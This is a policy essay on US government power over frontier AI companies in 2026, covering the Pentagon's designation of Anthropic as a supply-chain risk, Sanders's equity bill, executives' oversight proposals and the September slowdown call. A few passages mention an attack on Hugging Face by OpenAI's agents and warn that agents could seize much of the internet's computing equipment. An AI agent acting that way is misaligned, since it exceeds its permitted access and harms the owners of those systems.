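*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Next Web reached a similar conclusion because companies cannot evaluate or challenge a threshold they can't see. The order alone does not justify calling this licensing, since a company could legally ignore it. Better evidence came ten days after Trump signed it, when the government used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The Brennan Center (2026)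 called that ban "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. A company deciding whether to volunteer its next model knows that officials also have this stronger power and have already used it on a competitor.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government whose officials wanted Anthropic to be careful about releasing Mythos had earlier punished the company for restricting military use of its models. Relations had been good at first. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans,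 and the Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security risk.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits once the military had installed a model, because it could not see what people asked the model, change how it behaved or switch it off. The Pentagon could probably have broken the limits without the company noticing, so the two sides were arguing mainly about who had the right to set them.

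Hegseth answered that the law should set them. On 9 January 2026 he ordered the department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At the meeting on 24 February where he gave Anthropic three days to comply, he called its concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception, though a commander can hardly wait for a company's answer in the middle of an operation.

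Amodei argued more narrowly that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer weakens the complaint about a veto, because a company willing to lose the contract can't stop the military from using another company's model for the same work. The complaint would be much more serious if only one company had a model good enough for the job.

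On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Agencies outside the dispute, including the Treasury and the State Department, dropped Claude within days. The Pentagon then formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company.

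Michael made the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic was hostile and could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Two days later he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Either he did not really think Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, or he was about to sign a contract with it despite thinking so.

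Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws, as it explained in its brief to the Washington court (Anthropic, 2026). The cases went in opposite directions.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 law on defence purchasing, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A 2018 law on federal purchasing, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
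| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The California judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The judge also held that the designation did not fit the 2010 law, which Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The law does not let the secretary forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

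The court in Washington accepted the department's lack of trust in Anthropic as sufficient reason to label the company a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). This fear could apply to the next model, which Anthropic could train to refuse certain tasks, so it does not depend on secret access to a model the military has already installed. The California judge had considered a similar concern and found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage a model, partly because the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the military uses it.

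The judges in Washington were also more reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon in wartime. In April, they refused to suspend the designation after weighing the military's needs during a conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They still called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation in their order, which was published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

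The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. It does not revive the ban on unrelated business that the California judge struck down. Axios expected the government to appeal that decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and in November the court had not yet answered. Morse thinks it will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

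The judges were referring to the war on Iran, which began the day after Trump's ban. Early in the war, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The military was choosing targets with the help of Maven, which is made by the defence software company Palantir and reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any. Until the findings are public, the strike is weak evidence for either side of the argument about limits on military use. Anthropic's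 two restrictions might not have applied anyway, since they covered weapons that act without a human decision.

### Soft nationalisation, one step at a time

The disputes of 2026 show how a government can gain power over a frontier company without buying a share of it. The government starts by setting conditions in its contracts, as any large customer can. Without new legislation, Hegseth's January memo set the same condition for every company that wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon. At this stage a company can still refuse and lose only the contract.

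Security clearances make it harder for an AI company to leave defence work. Vetting takes a long time, so a company with a clearance has something valuable to lose. Other defence contractors then build products on its model, and it comes to depend on their business too. Anthropic told the Washington court that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon was worth.

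The government needs emergency powers only when a company refuses its requests, and threatening to use them may be enough. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. Anthropic's rivals saw the government cut off Anthropic, one of the country's best-known AI companies, the day after it publicly refused. They may agree to the government's next request without a legal threat.

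Government review of models before release extends its influence to companies that don't depend on the Pentagon for business. Unlike contracts and clearances, which affect a company's work for the government, review also affects its ordinary customers. By the end of June, officials had influenced who could buy the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

This roughly matches the gradual build-up that Convergence Analysis predicted, but the order of events looks improvised. The administration tried its harshest measures in February, moved to voluntary testing agreements in May and returned to compulsory measures in June.

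The government also needed the companies almost as much as they needed it. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court, news reports indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. White House officials were discussing other ways to work with the company. Anthropic could hold out for so long partly because the government wanted its model, which gave it more bargaining power than a company with an ordinary model would have had.

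### Objections from inside the security camp

Many people who share the administration's aims think it has used these powers badly. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and so did a group of former senior national security officials. OpenAI and Google employees also supported it in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

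Anthropic warns that the September ruling lets the government punish any American company that refuses a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That would be a problem for the military as well as the companies, because some of the best suppliers may decide not to sell to the Pentagon if doing so means risking a government-wide ban over a disagreement about terms. The Pentagon could reply that it had plenty of other suppliers in February and that none of them had complained.

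Other critics think control will help China. At the end of June, Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and give Chinese companies an opening to sell competing models abroad. Trump had the same fear in May when he refused to sign the first version of his order.

The harm from a delay depends on what the government delays. A 30-day review costs the company a month of sales and keeps the model from customers for that month, but the company can continue working on its next model, and the American government has a model during the review that China does not. A ban on foreign users is more harmful, because a business in Germany or Japan that loses its American model overnight has a good reason to try a Chinese one and may remain wary of American models after the ban ends. Stratfor's warning is therefore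 more convincing about the export controls on Fable 5 than about the review.

Full nationalisation could be slower still. Officials would have to take over companies that depend on a few highly paid researchers, who could resign. But a government that owned several laboratories could combine their computers and stop them from duplicating each other's work, which is why some people who want to beat China favour a state project. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, so neither side has direct evidence.

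Sacks objects to government control even if it would help America win. In the statement Lichtenberg quotes, Sacks attacked Sanders's plan for public ownership, arguing that there was no point in beating China only to end up with a "CCP-style social credit system" at home. The phrase refers to the Chinese Communist Party's schemes for monitoring and rating its citizens. Sacks's argument applies at least as well to the Pentagon's demand in February, since mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow.

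## The case against government control

Opponents of government ownership of AI companies include Trump's former AI adviser, libertarian lawyers, free-market think tanks, many Republicans in Congress and some socialists. Most have focused on Sanders's bill, which would give the government half the shares in large AI companies. Some want more regulation of AI, and others want almost none.

### Government power over information

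David Sacks worries about what a government could do if it controlled the systems people use to find information. In a post covered by Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, he told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency that an AI run by the central government would be worse. He said such a system could "curate reality", rewrite history, watch Americans on a vast scale and give benefits only to people who behaved as officials wanted, which would make the limits social media companies put on posts during COVID look mild.

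A government can do more with control of frontier AI than a company can. A company can close the account of a customer whose opinions it dislikes, but it cannot prosecute the customer or stop their pension. Competition also gives people some protection now, since anyone who distrusts ChatGPT can switch to Claude. But under Sanders's bill, the same seven commissioners would vote half the shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

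The R Street Institute cites a recent attempt by an official to influence speech. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump. But Carr's power comes from licensing, not from owning shares in the broadcasters, so his threats are at least as good an argument against licensing AI models as against owning AI companies. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, a Cato Institute article, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) raise a danger more specific to ownership. They ask whether a stake would give officials access to personal data, such as what people tell chatbots, that the government could not otherwise obtain.

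Supporters of ownership answer that a few executives already have much of this power and that voters cannot remove them. *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law review article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz that inspired Sanders's bill, argues that owners can see inside a company and act before it does harm, whereas regulators usually react afterwards. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, Somin (2026) argues that a few billionaires do not dominate AI, because ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other products compete for customers. Competition does discipline companies that treat their customers badly, but it does much less for people who aren't customers, such as a clerk whose employer buys the software.

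In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz also defend the commission that would hold the shares, comparing it to the Federal Reserve, whose design is supposed to limit politicians' influence. NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea* reports that Trump has broken with his party's traditional support for the Fed's independence, which makes the comparison less reassuring than it used to be. One party could also hold four of the commission's seven seats. Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want someone like Trump to control the AI industry.

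The power of AI executives is a good reason for some public check, but it need not be ownership. A law that every company had to follow, with courts to enforce it, could restrain executives without giving officials votes on company boards.

### A tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". If officials take a house to build a road, they have to pay the owner what it is worth. The rule doesn't apply to taxes, which would raise nothing if the government had to pay them back. Sanders's bill calls the transfer of shares a tax and pays the companies nothing for them. If a court decided that the transfer was a taking, the government would owe about $7 trillion on Sanders's estimate, roughly what it spends in a year.

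Somin, a law professor, thinks the bill is plainly a taking. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept cable television equipment on part of a roof. Somin argues that if occupying part of a roof counts as a taking, so does acquiring half of a company. He adds that calling the transfer a tax doesn't change this, because otherwise the government could seize a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land. Sanders also says openly that he wants control, and control over how property is used is one of an owner's main rights. But *Loretto* helps Somin less than it seems to, because it concerned permanent physical occupation, which a transfer of shares doesn't involve.

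Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the power to tax lets Congress claim property without paying its market value, if the property serves the general welfare. They also argue that existing shareholders would keep all their shares, because the company would pay the tax in new shares. But each shareholder's stake in the company would shrink by half, and a court might care more about that loss than about how the Treasury got its stock.

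Taxes don't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay. A 2015 ruling weakened that precedent. The court held that a federal order making raisin growers hand over part of their crop was a taking, and distinguished the earlier case because the oysters had belonged to Maryland in the first place. Sanders could argue that AI companies also used something that belonged to everyone, but most of the books and songs they used belonged to particular people, not to the federal government.

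Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite three tests for telling a tax from a taking. A tax normally falls on a broad group, doesn't single out a particular piece of property, and pays for the general welfare instead of one specific project. The bill does fairly well on the first and third tests, since it covers every AI company above a revenue threshold and would fund payments to all Americans. It does badly on the second because each company would have to pay in its own shares.

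Bearer-Friend and Polcz call a closely related question the biggest hurdle. No court has decided whether publicly traded shares are fungible, as money is, meaning that one unit is as good as another. Investors often treat such shares as equivalent to cash, which helps the bill. But Sanders wants the shares partly for their voting rights, which cash doesn't carry, and the two professors did not have a controlling stake in mind when they designed the tax. They also expect companies to argue that it is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. It is unclear exactly how far that rule reaches.

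Somin's argument is strongest against a large voting stake for which the government pays nothing. It would not apply if OpenAI gave the government 5% of the company, and Somin considers deals like Trump's "less obviously unconstitutional". Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that such a gift would be voluntary, because the government awards contracts, brings antitrust cases and influences where companies can build data centres.

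### What earlier government stakes suggest

Free-market think tanks argue that a government that owns part of a company will push it towards political goals, and that investors will then put less money into it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* claims that a government that shares in profits will "inevitably" share in running the business. That claim is too strong, since American public pension funds have $5.3 trillion in assets, and New York State's fund keeps more than 40% of its money in publicly traded shares without running the companies. But pension funds own small pieces of many companies, while Sanders wants the government to have seats on AI companies' boards.

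The Trump administration's stakes in companies are better evidence. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) reports that Intel's share price rose more than sixfold in the ten months after the government invested, then fell by almost 40% between June and August 2026. The Cato Institute calculates that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August if its shares had only kept pace with the rest of the chip industry over the past year. Lincicome thinks investors put much of this money into Intel in pursuit of political favour and that it should have gone to better companies, though he attributes some of the rise to the chief executive's turnaround plan.

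Lutnick's lobbying for Intel also overlapped with the government's other powers. When Apple's Tim Cook visited the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption. The government did not need its votes at Intel to apply this pressure. The Pentagon also invested $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of the defence company L3Harris. Three months later, L3Harris had two large new contracts for missile engines. That may be favouritism, but a government that wanted more missiles would have had reason both to invest and to award the contracts.

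Defenders of Sanders's bill can accept nearly all of this. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call company-by-company deals a form of corruption and want a law that applies the same tax to everyone. Huddleston and DeHaven ask what would have happened if the government had backed Yahoo or MySpace when each seemed unbeatable. A uniform tax would also ease that worry, because a fund that owned half of every large AI company would not have to pick a winner.

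The company would still make political decisions, because its directors would have a legal duty to consider workers and the environment as well as profit. The R Street Institute quotes reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found "politically motivated ownership interference" makes state-owned companies less efficient. R Street and Lincicome object to the veto that kept the Granite City steelworks open because the plant was unprofitable and out of date, though the veto did protect jobs.

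Lenders might also ignore the bill's ban on using the fund for rescues. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* cites a good precedent in government-sponsored enterprises such as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their debt stated that the United States did not guarantee it, but the government repeatedly stepped in to help them. Lenders who expect a rescue watch a company less closely, so its managers can take bigger risks.

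Companies would pay the tax in shares and keep their cash, but the same article wrongly describes it as a tax on gross receipts, which would leave unprofitable AI developers with less money to reinvest.

Raising new money would become harder, though, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves expect less investment. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of which belongs to the public fund, and it raises $10 billion by selling new shares, which brings its value to $110 billion. Because the bill makes the company issue an equal number of shares to the government, the public's half grows from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the old private owners with $45 billion, or $5 billion less than before. They would agree to the sale only if they expected the $10 billion to add at least $20 billion to the company's value. Many worthwhile projects would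 add less than that, and companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider slower development a smaller problem than the harm AI already does. People who want to slow AI down might see it as a benefit. But slower development would make the public's shares less valuable, so supporters who mainly want large payments should take it seriously.

### The socialist objection

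Some socialists oppose Sanders's bill because they think it would make the public a partner in an attack on workers. They argue in Jacobin that skilled workers can ask for higher wages only until employers find a cheaper source of the same knowledge. In their view, investors spend billions on AI to create that source and turn the savings on wages into profit. They think public ownership would not change this purpose, so they want a movement against AI instead of a share in it.

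The bill's finances give this objection some force. The fund's payments would depend on AI companies' success, and some of that success would come from helping employers spend less on wages. A commissioner who stopped a company from selling software that replaces clerks might also reduce everyone's yearly payment.

Dustin Guastella makes the socialist case for the bill in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He agrees that investors are betting on AI to make many workers redundant, but he shares Sanders's view that the public built AI and so has a claim to own it. He also fears a bubble, since AI stocks make up about a third of the stock market and a crash could damage the world economy. If taxpayers have to bail out the industry, he wants them to own it afterward, which he thinks should have been the lesson of 2008.

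A public stake would help with only one of Guastella's two fears. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, AI companies should be very valuable, and the fund could pay some of that value to people who lost their jobs. If the bubble bursts because AI disappoints, fewer people will lose jobs to it, but the fund's half stake in failed companies will be worth little.

Guastella still has a stronger argument than the socialists who reject ownership. Refusing to own AI companies doesn't stop them from cheapening labour, and it leaves all the profit with the present shareholders. A movement powerful enough to stop employers from using AI could probably also take over the AI companies and decide which products they sold.

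Other critics on the left want a different kind of public control. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that the people whose lives AI changes should decide how companies develop and use it, and that under Trump, nationalisation alone would deepen AI's worst harms. It also reports Cecilia Rikap's objection that American nationalisation would be unjust to the rest of the world, whose data also trained the models. In *Nationalization*, an article on the Communist Party USA's website, Case (2026) calls for international control of AI and the energy that powers it. That would be fairer than an American fund, but it would require the United States and China to give up control of a technology both regard as a strategic asset.

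### Republicans and the limits of the opposition

These opponents would struggle to agree on an alternative to public ownership. Somin accepts limits on dangerous uses of AI, particularly in warfare and surveillance. The R Street Institute would allow broad taxes and general regulations but not licensing. Huddleston and DeHaven would start with existing laws and put more safeguards on the government's own use of AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects even to the wage supports and public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed. Josh Hawley, who wants tougher rules for AI companies, told NOTUS that public ownership would combine "the worst of the big bureaucrats with the Big Tech monopolist".

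Opponents also face a public that likes government control more than they do. Sacks admits that Sanders's plan appeals even to conservatives, and blames Altman and Amodei for talking up AI's risks without explaining its benefits. He wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* calls the plan's tax confiscation, but concedes that many conservatives seem interested in similar plans.

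Many Republicans in Congress reject Trump's version as well. At least a dozen House and Senate offices opposed federal stakes in AI companies when NOTUS asked them in June. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate committee that covers technology, said the government should not hold equity in any private company. In September, Rand Paul of Kentucky said the administration was moving towards socialism (James, 2026, *Paul questions Trump administration's move toward more government stakes in private companies*).

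Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, has shown how Trump's supporters might defend his stakes in companies without accepting Sanders's. He called the Intel deal "brilliant," saying that Biden was going to give the company $10 billion for nothing, while Trump got 10% of it for the same money. Moreno wanted more details before judging a stake in AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Investing US Funds in Intel Is Strategy, Not Socialism* defended the deal by arguing that China would define the next strategic technologies if the United States hesitated. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, predicted that Republicans would say Sanders wanted socialism while Trump only wanted a better deal for taxpayers.

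Intel agreed to its deal and received money, whereas Sanders would take shares by law and pay nothing. But Sanders made Moreno's argument for the Intel deal before Moreno did. In 2022 Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, proposed an amendment requiring chipmakers to give the government shares or similar rights in return for subsidies, but the Senate did not adopt it. Moreno's argument also wouldn't justify the stake that OpenAI has discussed, since OpenAI would give the shares away rather than exchange them for a subsidy.

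DeHaven thinks that Republicans conceded the principle when they let Trump buy into private companies, and that the parties can now argue only about who uses the shares and for what.

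## How technology executives are responding

Most heads of AI companies accept a larger role for government than these critics do, and several asked for one in 2026. But they want officials to check what their companies do without running the companies, and they disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a model's release.

Some executives have changed their minds more than once. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei, his main rival, that the whole industry should slow down.

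### Karp's warning

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, thinks nationalisation is coming and that other executives are making it more likely. In the first week of June 2026, just after Sanders announced his ownership bill, Karp told the talk show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" AI companies. Lichtenberg reports that Karp had been telling leading executives this for six months, and that he thought too many of them assumed America would never nationalise the companies. According to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026), Karp expects full nationalisation within two years, by which time the 50% Sanders asked for would look moderate.

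Karp mainly wanted executives to be more careful about what they say. Some companies lay off workers because a competitor is beating them, then credit AI because investors like to hear it. Karp said that an executive who does this might as well sign up for Sanders's manifesto. Technology companies had already laid off more than 142,000 people that year, and several cited their investment in AI. More honest announcements might calm people angry about exaggerated claims, but they would not help workers whom AI had really replaced.

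### Oversight without a takeover

Until 2026 Amodei asked mainly for transparency laws, which make companies publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this gradual approach "dangerously naive" for someone who expected powerful AI within a year or two. California's transparency law came nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

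By 10 June 2026, when he published the essay, Amodei had accepted much of that criticism. He wrote that the risks had arrived, and proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests. He added that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

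But Amodei also worried that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He described a drone army that obeys unlawful orders, and a surveillance system that works out people's private thoughts from data that officials can already buy. A government that owned the frontier companies could build both more easily, so his fear of state power is a reason to keep the companies private even as officials gain the power to block models.

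On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for how this power could work. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Both of Sanders's bills use the same 10^25 threshold. Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would review the results and publish an opinion.

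A government agency could act in any of these cases:

- The company has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the company or stop it from releasing more large models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers several optional limits on these powers. Congress could make the agency go to court for each penalty, except in emergencies, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of how dangerous a model is.

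Under that second limit, officials who thought a model was dangerous could not stop a company that had followed the procedure unless the company or its evaluator agreed. The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for a lenient one and suggests the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

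OpenAI had published a weaker proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the proposal's evaluator could not block a release. The institute also found that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

Two days after Anthropic published its framework, the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the move. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban covered even foreign employees of American companies and security specialists at international partners. Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block models, but under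 known rules and with protection against arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that officials had shown they could stop a model but had not settled who should make that decision or on what evidence.

*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter article opposed to licensing, suggested that the ban might help Anthropic by letting it offer its own plan as a more orderly replacement. That is possible, but Anthropic had already published the plan, and losing more than two weeks of sales would be an expensive way to promote it.

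Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that in August Amodei endorsed a different model, a central regulator like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, but it is further from direct government control than the aviation agency. Sacks still accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

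In a CBS interview in September, Amodei said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI. *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he suggested joint governance and did not want the government to have sole control. That is close to what he wrote in June. He had apparently not changed his mind over the summer about who should own AI companies, although he had about how fast they should build AI.

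### The September call for a slowdown

Employees asked for a slowdown before executives did. In July, 1,134 AI company employees signed a letter asking the government to develop ways to control the pace of AI. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. An Anthropic researcher resigned that month, warning of AI's threat to humanity.

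On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and three of his main competitors endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) gives the sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" an hour after publication. Altman agreed early in the afternoon, and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but its details needed work.

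Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable but no better behaved agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

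His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

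In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list the international agreements Amodei had in mind, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could test models before release, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, or agree to slow all AI development substantially. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

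None of this would stop AI development. Altman said progress would still be rapid but slower than it could be, because safety checks and monitoring take time and money. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now hoped to gain an extra year or two for that research.

China makes that hard to achieve. Amodei acknowledged that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. If that lead is less than a year, democracies can't gain the time he wants by themselves, and most of the benefit depends on an agreement with Beijing. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic". She suggested holding companies responsible for the risks they create and limiting their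 access to electricity and water, which governments could do without a treaty.

Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies dismissed the executives' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that serve the companies being regulated.

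In November, Amodei (2026) again called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Any company may slow its AI development by itself, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers much as an agreement to raise prices does. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled.

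Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would be making nearly the same argument if they said competition was making their models unsafe. They would have a stronger defence if they agreed only on how to test for a danger, since each could still develop models as fast as it liked.

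Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before addressing AI safety. They disagree less than it seems, because OpenAI can admit evaluators or delay its own model without anyone's permission, and Amodei had also committed Anthropic to taking the first step of his plan on its own. A waiver would matter for the second step, in which companies would agree on limits.

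Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everybody. Gomez has an interest in the matter because Cohere competes with those companies, but the objection is a good one. If every company agrees to slow to the same rate, the leader tends to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed the slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also suggest how to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

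On 18 September, less than a week after the executives' statements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's new name for xAI). They claim that the executives' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

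The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed on something. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that point to an agreement. Praising an essay is not a promise to delay a product, and the executives did not announce a common limit. Altman's statement that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators is more specific, but it is hard to see how admitting evaluators would harm subscribers.

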